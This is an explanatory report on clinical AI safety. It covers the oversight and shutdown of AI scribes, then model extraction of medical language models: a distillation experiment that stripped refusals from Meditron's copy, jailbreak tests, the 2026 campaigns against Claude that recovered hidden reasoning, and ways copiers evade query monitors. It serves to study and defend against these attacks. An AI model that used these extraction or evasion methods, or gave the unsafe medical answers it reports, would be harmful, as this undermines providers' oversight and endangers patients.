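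The Saint-Luc pilot produced several near misses. The assistant confused preventive and therapeutic doses of blood thinners and miscalculated a score for bleeding risk. It also left out pathology results, which made one doctor suspect it could read imaging reports but not pathology reports. The team found that the hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology results correctly, so they never reached the prompt. A more capable model would not have solved this problem.

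These errors are not a representative sample, because physicians noticed and reported all of them. Errors that clinicians miss, such as the false demyelination result in England, are discovered only if the patient or a later doctor questions the note.

### Switching off a tool that staff depend on

If the cause is unknown or the possible harm is severe, the hospital may have to stop using the tool before it has a fix, so someone needs the authority to do this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives a radiology example in which a group of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers can restrict the tool, suspend it or require an update. In November, ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026).

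When COVID-19 arrived, the University of Michigan's hospital had a committee with the authority to deactivate models. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson et al., 2021) describes how the hospital deactivated Epic's sepsis model in April 2020, because the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis and the model was producing spurious alerts. Clinicians could see those alerts, but they would have no such warning if an AI scribe started to omit allergies.

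A hospital can often do something less drastic than a full shutdown.

| Response | When it fits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off one feature, such as suggested medication lists | The fault affects only that feature | The same cause may affect other features |
| Return to the previous version | The fault began with an update | The vendor must have kept that version, and its old faults return |
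| Suspend use for some visits, such as those with interpreters | The fault affects an identifiable group | Those patients lose any benefit of the tool |
| Switch the tool off everywhere | The cause is unknown and the harm could be severe | All staff must work without it at once |

Switching off the tool gets harder the more useful it has been. Meijer and de Jong measured about 30% less documentation time with their scribe, so losing it would increase clinicians' current documentation time by about 43%. A clinic that had used the saved time to book more patients would have no spare time for the extra work. Rushed notes also contain errors, so switching off the tool isn't necessarily safer.

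Clinicians may also lose some of the skill they need to work without the tool. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect polyps. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, and spotting polyps is a different skill from writing notes. The result still supports Kellogg and colleagues' recommendation that professionals regularly practise important tasks without AI.

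Hospitals could combine this practice with a rehearsal in which a clinic works without its scribe for one day every few months. The clinic would find out how many patients it can see that way, and it could use the same plan if the vendor's servers failed.

It also helps to decide on a stopping rule before launch. For example, a hospital might suspend a scribe if it omits more than one allergy in the 300 scripted penicillin consultations. Without a rule, staff have to argue about the threshold when they have most to lose from a shutdown.

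### Warning the vendor and other hospitals

A hospital needs to tell the vendor about a serious error quickly, because other hospitals may be using the same version. A useful report includes the log entry for the faulty note, with the patient's identity removed where possible. Where the law doesn't require anyone to report such errors, as with most AI scribes in the United States, other hospitals may learn of the problem only if the vendor chooses to tell them.

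To provide another route for reporting, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network on 25 August to collect and investigate AI errors and malfunctions in patient care. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes the aim as closing a critical gap in clinical data. A hospital that sees a strange error once can't tell whether it was a fluke, but ECRI could recognise a pattern if five hospitals reported the same error.

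The network has the same weakness as the feedback button in Brussels, because it depends on voluntary reports. ECRI also won't know how many notes each product drafted without a problem, so a product with many reports may be dangerous, or it may just have many users or users who are unusually diligent about reporting. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) found reporting in the FDA's database so uneven that a handful of products accounted for almost all the reports about AI devices.

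In November ECRI said it would also work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and it is looking for US hospitals to help develop a framework for evaluating the devices. This work could supply the missing usage figures, but it concerns medical devices, so it may not cover most AI scribes. The hospitals that volunteer will probably be those that already monitor well.

Hospitals also need to be free to share what they find. Under federal rules, developers of certified record systems cannot stop customers from discussing safety problems, but a separately sold scribe may not be certified. A hospital that buys one should make sure the contract lets it send drafts and error reports to ECRI and other hospitals.

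## How a medical model can be copied through its outputs

Model extraction relies on distillation, a method developers often use on their own models to make a small, cheap "student" model from a large "teacher" model. In extraction, the teacher's owner has not agreed to this.

### From saved answers to a copy

Copying a medical model requires a set of questions, an account that can send them to the model, and an open model to start from. Public exam collections contain tens of thousands of medical questions. A script sends each question to the original model and stores the reply, and the copier then fine-tunes the open model on the pairs of questions and replies.

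During fine-tuning, the software calculates the probability *p* that the starting model gives to each fragment of the original's answer. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, the average of −ln *p*, which falls as *p* rises. For example, if the original's answer names apixaban and the copy gives that word a 20% chance, the loss for the word is 1.6. At a 90% chance, the loss is 0.1. After training on thousands of answers, the copy should also respond like the original to questions that were not in the collection.

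The copier never sees the inside of the original model. This distinguishes extraction from two other attacks that people often confuse with it.

| Attack | How it works | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | Ask ordinary questions and train on the answers | A different model that behaves similarly |
| Theft of weights | Break into the servers that hold the model, or bribe an insider | The original model, including its safety training |
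| Recovery of training data | Prompt the model to reproduce text it memorised | Pieces of that text, which could include patient records |

Extraction therefore doesn't normally expose patient records. It could accidentally expose one if the original model had memorised the record and repeated it in an answer, because the copier would save that answer.

The choice of questions also affects whether the copy learns to refuse harmful requests. If all the questions are harmless, the original model's answers will contain no refusals for the copy to learn from. The copy's response to a harmful request then depends on the starting model's safety training and how much of it survives the fine-tuning.

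### The Meditron experiment

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested this kind of copying on Meditron-7B, a medical model from the Swiss university EPFL. Meditron's weights are public, but the researchers used only its answers, as if it were running behind a company's API.

The researchers sent Meditron 48,000 questions from four public medical question sets, then used a random 25,000 of the question-and-answer pairs to fine-tune LLaMA-3 8B, a general model from Meta. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of weights, or about 17 million numbers, their version would train about 66,000. Fine-tuning therefore needed only one graphics processor and took 16 hours.

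Jahan and Sun put the cost of the attack at about $12, which works out to 75 cents an hour for the processor. It isn't clear whether this includes the queries, which came to 27.8 million tokens (word fragments). If a commercial provider charged $10 per million tokens, the queries would cost $278. The attack would still be cheap, but $12 is probably too low an estimate for copying a commercial product.

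To test safety, the researchers wrote 50 harmful medical requests in ten categories, such as drug misuse and dangerous home procedures. Another language model reworded these into 5,000 more. A classifier called LLaMA Guard labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the violation rates below are based on those labels.

| Test | Surrogate | Meditron-7B | Untuned LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 handwritten requests | 86% | 66% | 46% |
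| 5,000 generated requests | 65% | 49% | 48% |

The surrogate also gave unsafe answers to every request in a smaller test that used automated jailbreaks, which alter a prompt to get past a model's refusals.

Jahan and Sun conclude that the surrogate acquired Meditron's medical ability but not its safety. They call for "extraction-aware safety monitoring" and propose a prototype detector, DistillGuard++. Their conclusion depends on the surrogate having copied Meditron and on the copying having made it unsafe. The evidence for the first claim is weaker than for the second.

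### Did the surrogate copy Meditron?

The researchers used BERTScore and cosine similarity to compare the models' answers to harmless medical questions kept out of the training set. BERTScore compares the meanings of the words in two texts, and cosine similarity compares the texts as a whole. On both measures, a higher score means the answers are more similar.

| Pair of models | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
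|---|---|---|
| Surrogate and Meditron | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Untuned LLaMA-3 and Meditron | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Surrogate and untuned LLaMA-3 | 0.541 | 0.509 |

The similarity scores give little evidence that fine-tuning LLaMA-3 copied Meditron. Fine-tuning moved the surrogate further from Meditron by BERTScore and only slightly closer by cosine similarity. The surrogate remained much closer to the original LLaMA-3 than to Meditron, and only about 4% of the words in its answers overlapped with Meditron's.

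Jahan and Sun acknowledge some of this when they present the results. But in their discussion, they say the surrogate achieved a high BERTScore of 0.5411 and a cosine similarity of 0.5093 "with the teacher". Those scores measure its similarity to untuned LLaMA-3. The correct figures for the surrogate and the teacher don't support the claim of a high-fidelity copy.

The training record makes the low similarity harder to explain. The loss fell from 1.79 to 0.15, which means the typical probability the surrogate gave each token of Meditron's training answers rose from 17% to 86%. A model that predicts Meditron's wording this well on training questions should produce fairly similar wording on new questions from the same sources. The surrogate may have memorised the training answers without learning to generalise, or the researchers may have used a different prompt format in the comparison, but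 the published results are not enough to tell which.

Jahan and Sun also report that more training data made the copy more faithful, with the BERTScore rising from 0.5366 at 5,000 answers to 0.5413 at 25,000. But when they repeated the training with different random seeds, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.0045, about as large as this improvement. These scores are also very close to those between the surrogate and untuned LLaMA-3, so they may not measure similarity to Meditron.

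Even high similarity would not show that medical ability had transferred, because two answers can be nearly identical as text yet recommend 5 mg and 50 mg of the same drug. The obvious test is to compare all three models' scores on medical exam questions, which would have been easy because the training questions came partly from exams. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports any test of medical accuracy, so the surrogate may be as accurate as Meditron on medical questions or no more accurate than LLaMA-3 was before training.

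### Is the difference in safety real?

The difference between the surrogate and Meditron on the 50 handwritten requests is unlikely to be due to chance. The classifier gave the two models different labels on 10 requests. It labelled 43 of the surrogate's responses unsafe and 33 of Meditron's, so in all 10 disagreements only the surrogate's response was labelled unsafe. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, the probability of all 10 going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002.

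The same calculation gives an even clearer result for the surrogate and untuned LLaMA-3. They differed on 22 requests, and the surrogate gave the unsafe answer on 21 of them. Fine-tuning on Meditron's answers therefore appears to have made LLaMA-3 much more likely to produce text that the classifier labels unsafe.

The 5,000 generated requests are rewordings of the same 50, so they add less evidence than 5,000 independent requests would. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse many of the others. The rewordings do show that the surrogate's higher violation rate doesn't depend on the exact wording.

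These results show less clearly what the surrogate lost. Jahan and Sun describe Meditron as safety-aligned, or trained to refuse harmful requests, but they assumed this. Meditron's developers advised against using it in medical applications without further alignment and testing. Its violation rate was 20 percentage points higher than untuned LLaMA-3's in the handwritten test and almost equal in the larger test, so by this measure Meditron had no additional safety that a copy could lose.

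Jahan and Sun also counted how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of abstaining. Meditron did so for 7 of the handwritten requests (14%), compared with 78% for untuned LLaMA-3 and 94% for the surrogate. Yet the classifier labelled 33 of Meditron's responses unsafe, so at least 26 of the unsafe responses were not substantive answers.

Meditron's violation rate is hard to reconcile with its many non-answers. The classifier may have reacted to the subject when Meditron repeated the harmful request or wandered off into related text, in which case Meditron is much safer than its violation rate indicates. Or the method for counting substantive answers may have missed many of them, in which case Meditron is much less safe than its refusals indicate. Clinicians could find out which by reading its 50 responses, but Jahan and Sun report no human check of the labels.

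The paper's breakdown by type of harm also contains an error. Jahan and Sun report that specialised advice, such as instructions for a dangerous medical procedure, made up 64.4% of the surrogate's unsafe responses and 47.5% of Meditron's. But they divided by the number of safe responses, and for the surrogate they used the wrong model's total. Dividing by the number of unsafe responses gives 52% for the surrogate, 50% for Meditron and 39% for untuned LLaMA-3. The surrogate gave more unsafe specialised advice than Meditron because it gave more unsafe responses overall, not because such advice made up a much larger share of them.

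Another training run might also have produced a different violation rate. Jahan and Sun say that safety failures persisted when they repeated the training, but they report only similarity scores for those repeats. Their surrogates trained on other amounts of data provide better evidence. Violation rates were 68% after 1,000 answers, 76% after 5,000, 86% after 10,000 and 84% after more than 20,000, all well above the untuned model's 46%. The increase over the untuned model therefore looks repeatable. The gap between the surrogate and Meditron is less certain, since the surrogate trained on 1,000 answers gave only one more unsafe response than Meditron.

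### Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals too

All the surrogates learned from Meditron's answers, so the experiment can't rule out that fine-tuning on any set of medical answers would have had the same effect.

The researchers could have separated these explanations by also fine-tuning LLaMA-3 on the same 25,000 questions with answers from another source, such as doctors or the question sets themselves. If the violation rate had again risen to about 86%, copying Meditron would have added nothing to the risk. If it had stayed near 46%, something in Meditron's answers would have been the likely cause of the increase.

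*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that harmless training data can weaken refusals in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. In the most thorough recent test, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models using five harmless datasets, and measured how often each version complied with harmful requests. Compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of them.

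How much the training weakened refusals depended heavily on the type of data. The researchers used LoRA to train 21 versions of the seven main models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and helpful answers. Refusals weakened in all 21, and compliance with harmful requests rose by a median of 22 percentage points. MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that Jahan and Sun also used, had little effect. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is a close relative of the surrogate's starting model. It complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before this training, 34% to 59% after training on instruction data, and at most 1.4% after training on MedQA or mathematics problems.

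The finding that medical questions alone did not make models unsafe could be read as support for Jahan and Sun, but their surrogate learned from Meditron's free-text answers, which may resemble Alpaca's helpful replies more than they resemble exam answers. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) identifies the structure of the answers as one of three factors that weaken safety during harmless fine-tuning. The surrogate also had far more training, about 4,700 steps compared with 200 in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. Jahan and Sun don't make clear whether they started from the version of LLaMA-3 that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. If they used the plain version, fine-tuning may simply have taught it to answer questions more directly.

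Cao and colleagues also studied what changes inside a model when its refusals weaken. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The probe still worked almost perfectly at the end of the request, even in versions that complied with most harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the activity for harmful requests had become more like the activity for harmless ones. The models still encoded that a request was harmful, but this information had less influence on what they wrote. A surrogate could therefore have detailed medical knowledge, including about what is dangerous, and still give dangerous instructions.

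The effect also varied by chance. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning with different random seeds, compliance typically differed by 5 points but sometimes by as much as 26, which is more than the 20-point gap between the surrogate and Meditron. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) therefore recommends repeating both the fine-tuning and the safety evaluation.

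Tests of existing medical models are the closest substitutes for the missing control, and their results conflict. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on the medical dataset UltraMedical gave unsafe responses 59.6 percentage points more often than the original model. The unsafe response rate rose by 10.1 points for another medical model, but fell from 59.7% to 23.9% for Aloe-Beta, whose training data included safety examples. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) instead found that UltraMedical models became safer and Aloe models became less safe. Both results could be right, because the second test concerned instructions for robots that assist patients and may have used different versions of the models.

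Medical fine-tuning can make a model much less safe without any copying, but it doesn't always. I expect violations to rise substantially in the control, although the MedQA result makes the size of the rise hard to predict.

It matters a great deal for prevention whether ordinary medical fine-tuning makes a model as unsafe as extraction does. If so, anyone could produce an equally unsafe medical model from public data, and stopping extraction would not prevent it. The question matters less for someone who receives dangerous advice from a surrogate, because a copier has to fine-tune a model anyway.

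### Copying without medical data or expertise

The Meditron experiment began with thousands of ready-made medical questions. By contrast, privacy law restricts access to medical images, which could make a model that reads X-rays harder to copy. *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called ADA-Steal that gets around this obstacle.

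ADA-Steal is a method for copying models that write radiology reports from X-rays. It uses publicly available non-medical images. Such images normally reveal little about how a radiology model handles real scans, because they look nothing like its usual inputs. The method adds adversarial noise to them, making small, calculated changes to the pixels that alter how the model responds. The attacker then collects the model's reports on the altered images and trains a copy on them.

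The researchers tested the method on two public collections of chest X-rays and reports, IU X-RAY and MIMIC-CXR, and concluded that an attacker can copy such a model without any medical data. Restricting access to patients' scans therefore doesn't prevent attackers from copying models trained on them. The result also fills a gap left by Jahan and Sun, who copied only text answers.

A copier may not need a list of medical topics. In *Query-Efficient Domain Knowledge Stealing Against Large Language Models*, Li, Yuan and colleagues describe a method that starts with general questions and identifies the original model's specialty from its answers. If an answer mentions anaphylaxis, their software asks what it is, what types exist, what it does in the body and what broader condition it belongs to. The software prioritizes questions on which the copy is least certain. When the two models disagree,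 it asks the original to explain the copy's mistake.

They tested the approach on medicine and finance and report better performance than earlier methods with significantly fewer queries. Fewer queries would make copying cheaper and leave less traffic for the provider to notice.

### The distillation campaigns of 2026

Commercial copying happens on a far larger scale than these experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Google and OpenAI also reported campaigns by Chinese companies that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories.

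| Anthropic's report | Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | MiniMax | Not stated | Over 13 million |
| February | Moonshot | Not stated | Over 3.4 million |
| February | DeepSeek | Not stated | Over 150,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
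| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added. At the campaign's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 23 minutes to send as many queries as Jahan and Sun did.

The companies usually reached Claude through resellers that ran large networks of fake accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Much of the copying targeted Claude's reasoning, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Reasoning is valuable training material because it shows a student model how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Anthropic normally hides the full reasoning, so the companies used special prompts to recover it.

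Anthropic could count these exchanges because they passed through its own servers, and it traced accounts using internet addresses, payment patterns and other records. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for limits on China's access to advanced chips, so it has a reason to emphasise the problem. On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of similar campaigns against American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies say the Chinese government probably knew about the copying but present no direct evidence that the government directed it.

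PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy had called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander". EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI industry depends on distillation. White House adviser Michael Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

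These campaigns mainly targeted coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, not medicine. They could still affect medical products, because many run on general foundation models. Someone who copies the foundation model may get much of the medical ability without querying the clinical product. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can pass on abilities even in subjects that the collected exchanges barely cover.

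Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to the copies. This is probably true of safeguards that run outside the model, such as software that screens requests, because a copier gets only the answers. It is less certain that a copy will stop refusing requests, because a company that distils Claude can give the new model its own safety training, and has some reason to if it intends to sell the model to the public. Someone who makes a private copy of a medical model has less reason to do this, and may not test whether the copy still refuses.

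## Detecting extraction and tracing copied models

A model provider or product vendor can look for copying by monitoring the queries it receives and by testing whether other models learned from its answers.

### Warning signs in the queries

A single query is rarely enough to detect extraction. The 48,000 queries in the Meditron experiment were ordinary medical questions, and a student could have sent any of them. Companies therefore look for patterns across many queries and accounts.

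| Sign | What copying can look like | Honest use that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | A new account runs at its limit from the first day | A hospital switches on a tool for every ward |
| Breadth of topics | One account asks evenly about every specialty | Clinicians from every department share one account |
| Similarity to public question sets | Thousands of queries nearly match published exam questions | A hospital tests the model before buying it |
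| Coordination | Separate accounts send similar prompts at the same times | Several clinics run the same software |

In their joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) tell companies to watch for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage and to compare each account's usage with its subscription. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic found coordinated accounts with identical traffic patterns, synchronised timing and shared payment methods.

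In health care, queries that look like an attempt to copy a model often have an innocent explanation. A hospital that reruns 300 scripted consultations every week to catch unannounced model updates sends the same repetitive, test-like queries that a copier might. Products with a narrow use are easier to protect. An AI scribe, for example, should receive transcripts of consultations, so thousands of exam questions would stand out.

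### Comparing new traffic with honest traffic

To compare queries by meaning, software passes each one through an encoder, a small language model that turns text into a list of a few hundred numbers called an embedding. Queries with similar meanings get similar numbers, even if they share few words. Clustering software then groups similar embeddings into topics, so the company can see how many topics an account covers and how evenly its queries are spread across them. The company can also measure how similar an account's queries are to the questions in a public exam collection.

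Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, combined embeddings with a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Their detector compares a batch of 1,500 new queries with batches of past honest queries:

MMD² = average similarity within the new batch + average similarity within the honest batch − 2 × average similarity between the two

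If both batches come from the same kind of use, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose the average similarity is 0.46 within the new batch, 0.40 within the honest batch and 0.41 between them. MMD² is then 0.46 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.41 = 0.04. To decide whether 0.04 is unusual, the detector computes MMD² for many pairs of honest batches and sets the alarm at the level that only 5% of those pairs exceed, so it needs no examples of extraction.

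The researchers tested the detector on 14 combinations of extraction and honest queries, and adapted older methods to the same task. The last three columns show how often each method raised an alarm when a copier had sent 5%, 10% or all of the queries in a batch.

| Method | False alarms on honest batches | 5% from a copier | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
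| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far queries lie from typical honest ones, was the most sensitive at 5%, but it also falsely flagged one honest batch in seven. PRADA, which came from work on image models, flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of copiers in its original form, which is no better than chance.

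One of the 14 combinations used medical extraction queries and medicine-related questions from real chatbot users. Liu and colleagues found that this was one of the easier combinations in which to detect extraction. But those users were members of the public, and clinicians' questions may look more like extraction queries.

Detection depends heavily on how much honest traffic is mixed with the copier's queries. If a copier sent the 48,000 Meditron queries through one account, they would fill 32 batches containing only extraction queries. The detector caught every batch of this kind, so the first alarm could come after the first batch, or about 3% of the queries. But if the copier spread the same queries over a month, sending 1,600 a day to a service that handles a million a day, and the company checked only the combined traffic, extraction would make up 0.16% of it, far below the 5% level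 at which detection was already unreliable. The service would also produce about 667 batches a day, so a false alarm rate of 0.3% would mean about two false alarms daily.

The reference set of honest queries must also be free of queries from copiers. When 1% of the set came from a copier, detection at the 5% level fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When 5% came from a copier, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches.

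### Copying spread over many accounts

Large copying campaigns use many accounts, each of which may look normal. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a provider could find such a group from the queries alone, without payment or network data. Khilar added 50 simulated copying accounts to real chatbot traffic. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each, which was typical for an honest user.

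The method summarises the topics each account asks about and subtracts what was normal over the previous four weeks. It then looks for groups of accounts that differ from normal in the same direction. It compares the most suspicious group with the most coordinated groups from earlier weeks, and raises an alarm only if the new group stands out more than nearly all of them. This comparison is needed because honest users also form groups, for example when a class works on the same homework.

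Methods that checked one account at a time caught almost none of the campaigns. On 17 weeks of traffic not used in the design, three versions of the group method caught campaigns built from a public question set in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks without copying.

However, the copying accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in these tests, a much larger share than a large provider should expect. When they made up 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that detected the copying reliably and kept false alarms low.

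The method also detects coordinated use that has nothing to do with copying. In the development tests, one version raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of weeks when honest groups ran a public maths test from 3 or 10 accounts, about as often as it did for copying. Hospitals that evaluate the same model with the same questions could trigger the same alarm.

Query monitoring worked better when combined with other evidence. If the provider already knew 30% of the accounts in a campaign, for example from shared payment details, the method could find 96% to 100% of them. That result assumed the provider knew the size of the campaign and could set its threshold with hindsight, so real performance would probably be lower.

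### Five copiers among 10,000 accounts

Even an accurate detector mostly flags honest customers when copiers are rare. If 5 of 10,000 accounts belong to copiers, a detector that catches 90% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts would flag about 100 honest accounts and four or five copiers.

| | Copiers | Honest accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,895 | 9,895.5 |
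| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only about 4% of the flagged accounts belong to copiers. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to copiers, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.045%. At the 1% rate, weekly checks would flag 41% of honest accounts at least once a year if the detector's errors were independent from week to week.

The company should therefore investigate an alarm before acting on it. If it next checks the customer's identity and payment details, and this check also catches 90% of copiers and wrongly implicates 1% of honest customers, about four copiers and one honest account would remain flagged. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. A second check of the same queries would probably flag the same hospital for the same reason.

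If the identity check leaves doubts, the company can limit how many queries the account sends while a person investigates. Suspension should come last, because hospital staff may depend on the tool. Suspending one account may also achieve little, because Anthropic reports that reseller networks replace banned accounts with new ones. Anthropic therefore looks for coordinated groups of accounts and shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers. It has also tightened identity checks for education, security research and start-up accounts, the types that fraudulent users exploited most.

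Rate limits can provide evidence too. Khilar proposes slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether its work moves to other accounts. Because the times are random, ordinary changes in traffic should not match them. In simulations, the test detected every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged honest teams with backup accounts 82% to 98% of the time. The test took 12 weeks and would slow down any honest customer in the group.

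### Changing the answers

The NSA, CISA and the FBI also advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect extraction, so that the answers are less useful for training. This looks like a bad idea for a medical product. In the example above, about 96% of the accounts that received altered answers would be honest, and some could belong to hospitals, whose clinicians would have no warning that the answers had changed. According to the advisory, the accused companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so a copier may be more likely than a doctor to notice the changes.

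Adding random errors to a model's answers is also an inefficient defence against copying. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) proves that, for models that give yes-or-no answers, randomising some answers raises the number of queries a copier needs by only a logarithmic factor. The errors average out over the many answers a copier collects, but a clinician who asks once could get a wrong answer.

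More selective changes can do better. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how a model chooses its next word so that its written reasoning is less useful for training a copy. In maths tests, models trained on the altered reasoning learned much less, but stronger alterations also made the original model less accurate. Maths answers are easy to check, whereas a medical version would need separate tests for doses, contraindications and omissions to measure any loss of quality.

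Query monitoring does not change the model's answers unless the company acts on an alarm, so its drawbacks are false alarms, the time spent investigating alarms, and the privacy risk of analysing queries.

### When copying looks like honest use

Some copying can't be detected from queries. If copiers' queries follow the same distribution as honest users' queries, any rule that flags 1% of honest users will also flag 1% of copiers, however good the encoder is.

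Khilar extends this argument to groups of accounts. Suppose honest groups that look exactly like a copying campaign appear in 20% of weeks. A monitor that detects the campaign with probability *q* will also raise an alarm with probability *q* for one of these honest groups, so they alone cause false alarms in a fraction 0.2*q* of weeks. If false alarms must be kept to 1% of weeks, the monitor can detect the campaign with a probability of at most 0.01 / 0.2, or 5%.

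An even stronger result holds for small decision trees, which are much simpler than language models. If a standard cryptographic assumption is true, no efficient monitor that watches queries can stop every attempt to copy such a model while still letting honest users query it freely. The proof doesn't cover language models directly, but it shows that poor detector design isn't the only source of the difficulty.

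The hardest case to detect may be a reseller that passes on real customers' requests and keeps the answers for training. Its traffic could be almost identical to ordinary use because the requests come from real customers. Khilar did not simulate this case, so it isn't clear how well monitoring would work.

A cap on queries limits what a copier can collect, but nobody knows where to set it. *OML* (2024), which concerns models that owners distribute to users, proves that perfect protection is impossible if an adversary can get unlimited authorised answers. It also derives a maximum safe number of answers, which depends on the model's complexity and the accuracy the copier wants. There is no agreed way to calculate this number for a clinical language model. A copier who starts from a capable open model also needs far fewer answers than one who starts from nothing.

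### The value of cost and delay

A detector can still be worthwhile if avoiding it makes copying slower or the copy worse. If a copying campaign differs even slightly from honest traffic, evidence builds up. The best sequential test raises an alarm after roughly ln(1/*α*) / *D* weeks on average, where *α* is the false alarm rate and *D* measures how much a week of copying differs from honest traffic. With a false alarm rate of 1% and *D* = 0.5, detection takes about nine weeks. If the copier halves *D*, it takes about 18.

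Campaigns that avoided detection also improved the copy less in Khilar's experiments. A small model that started with almost no ability in school maths gained 10.4 percentage points from 3,000 conspicuous queries, but 4.4 points from the best campaign that escaped every detector. Liu and colleagues found a smaller reduction in classifying film reviews, where less conspicuous queries lowered the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%.

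These results are encouraging, but they may not apply to medical models. Khilar found that inconspicuous queries made copying harder only when the copy lacked the skill at the start. Another small model that already had some maths ability gained 9.8 points from 100 queries, and inconspicuous queries worked equally well. Open general models already contain a lot of medical knowledge, so copying a medical product may be closer to this second case.

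Delaying a copier matters most when the copier wants the newest abilities. Anthropic reports that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A copier who gets the answers six months late may have copied an outdated model. But delay does less to prevent unsafe medical copies. One of Jahan and Sun's surrogates was much less safe than its starting model after 1,000 answers, fewer than the 1,500 queries the MMD detector needs to fill one batch.

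### Watermarks in the text

If monitoring fails, a company may still be able to show that another model learned from its own model's answers. One method is to watermark those answers with a statistical pattern in word choice that readers don't notice.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described the best-known design. Before the model chooses each word fragment, software uses the preceding text and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then makes green fragments slightly more likely. Someone who knows the rule can count the green fragments in a text and calculate:

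*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

*T* is the number of fragments, *G* is the number of green ones, and *γ* is the share of green fragments expected by chance. If half the vocabulary is green, 200 fragments of unmarked text should contain about 100 green ones. A text with 130 has a *z* of 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

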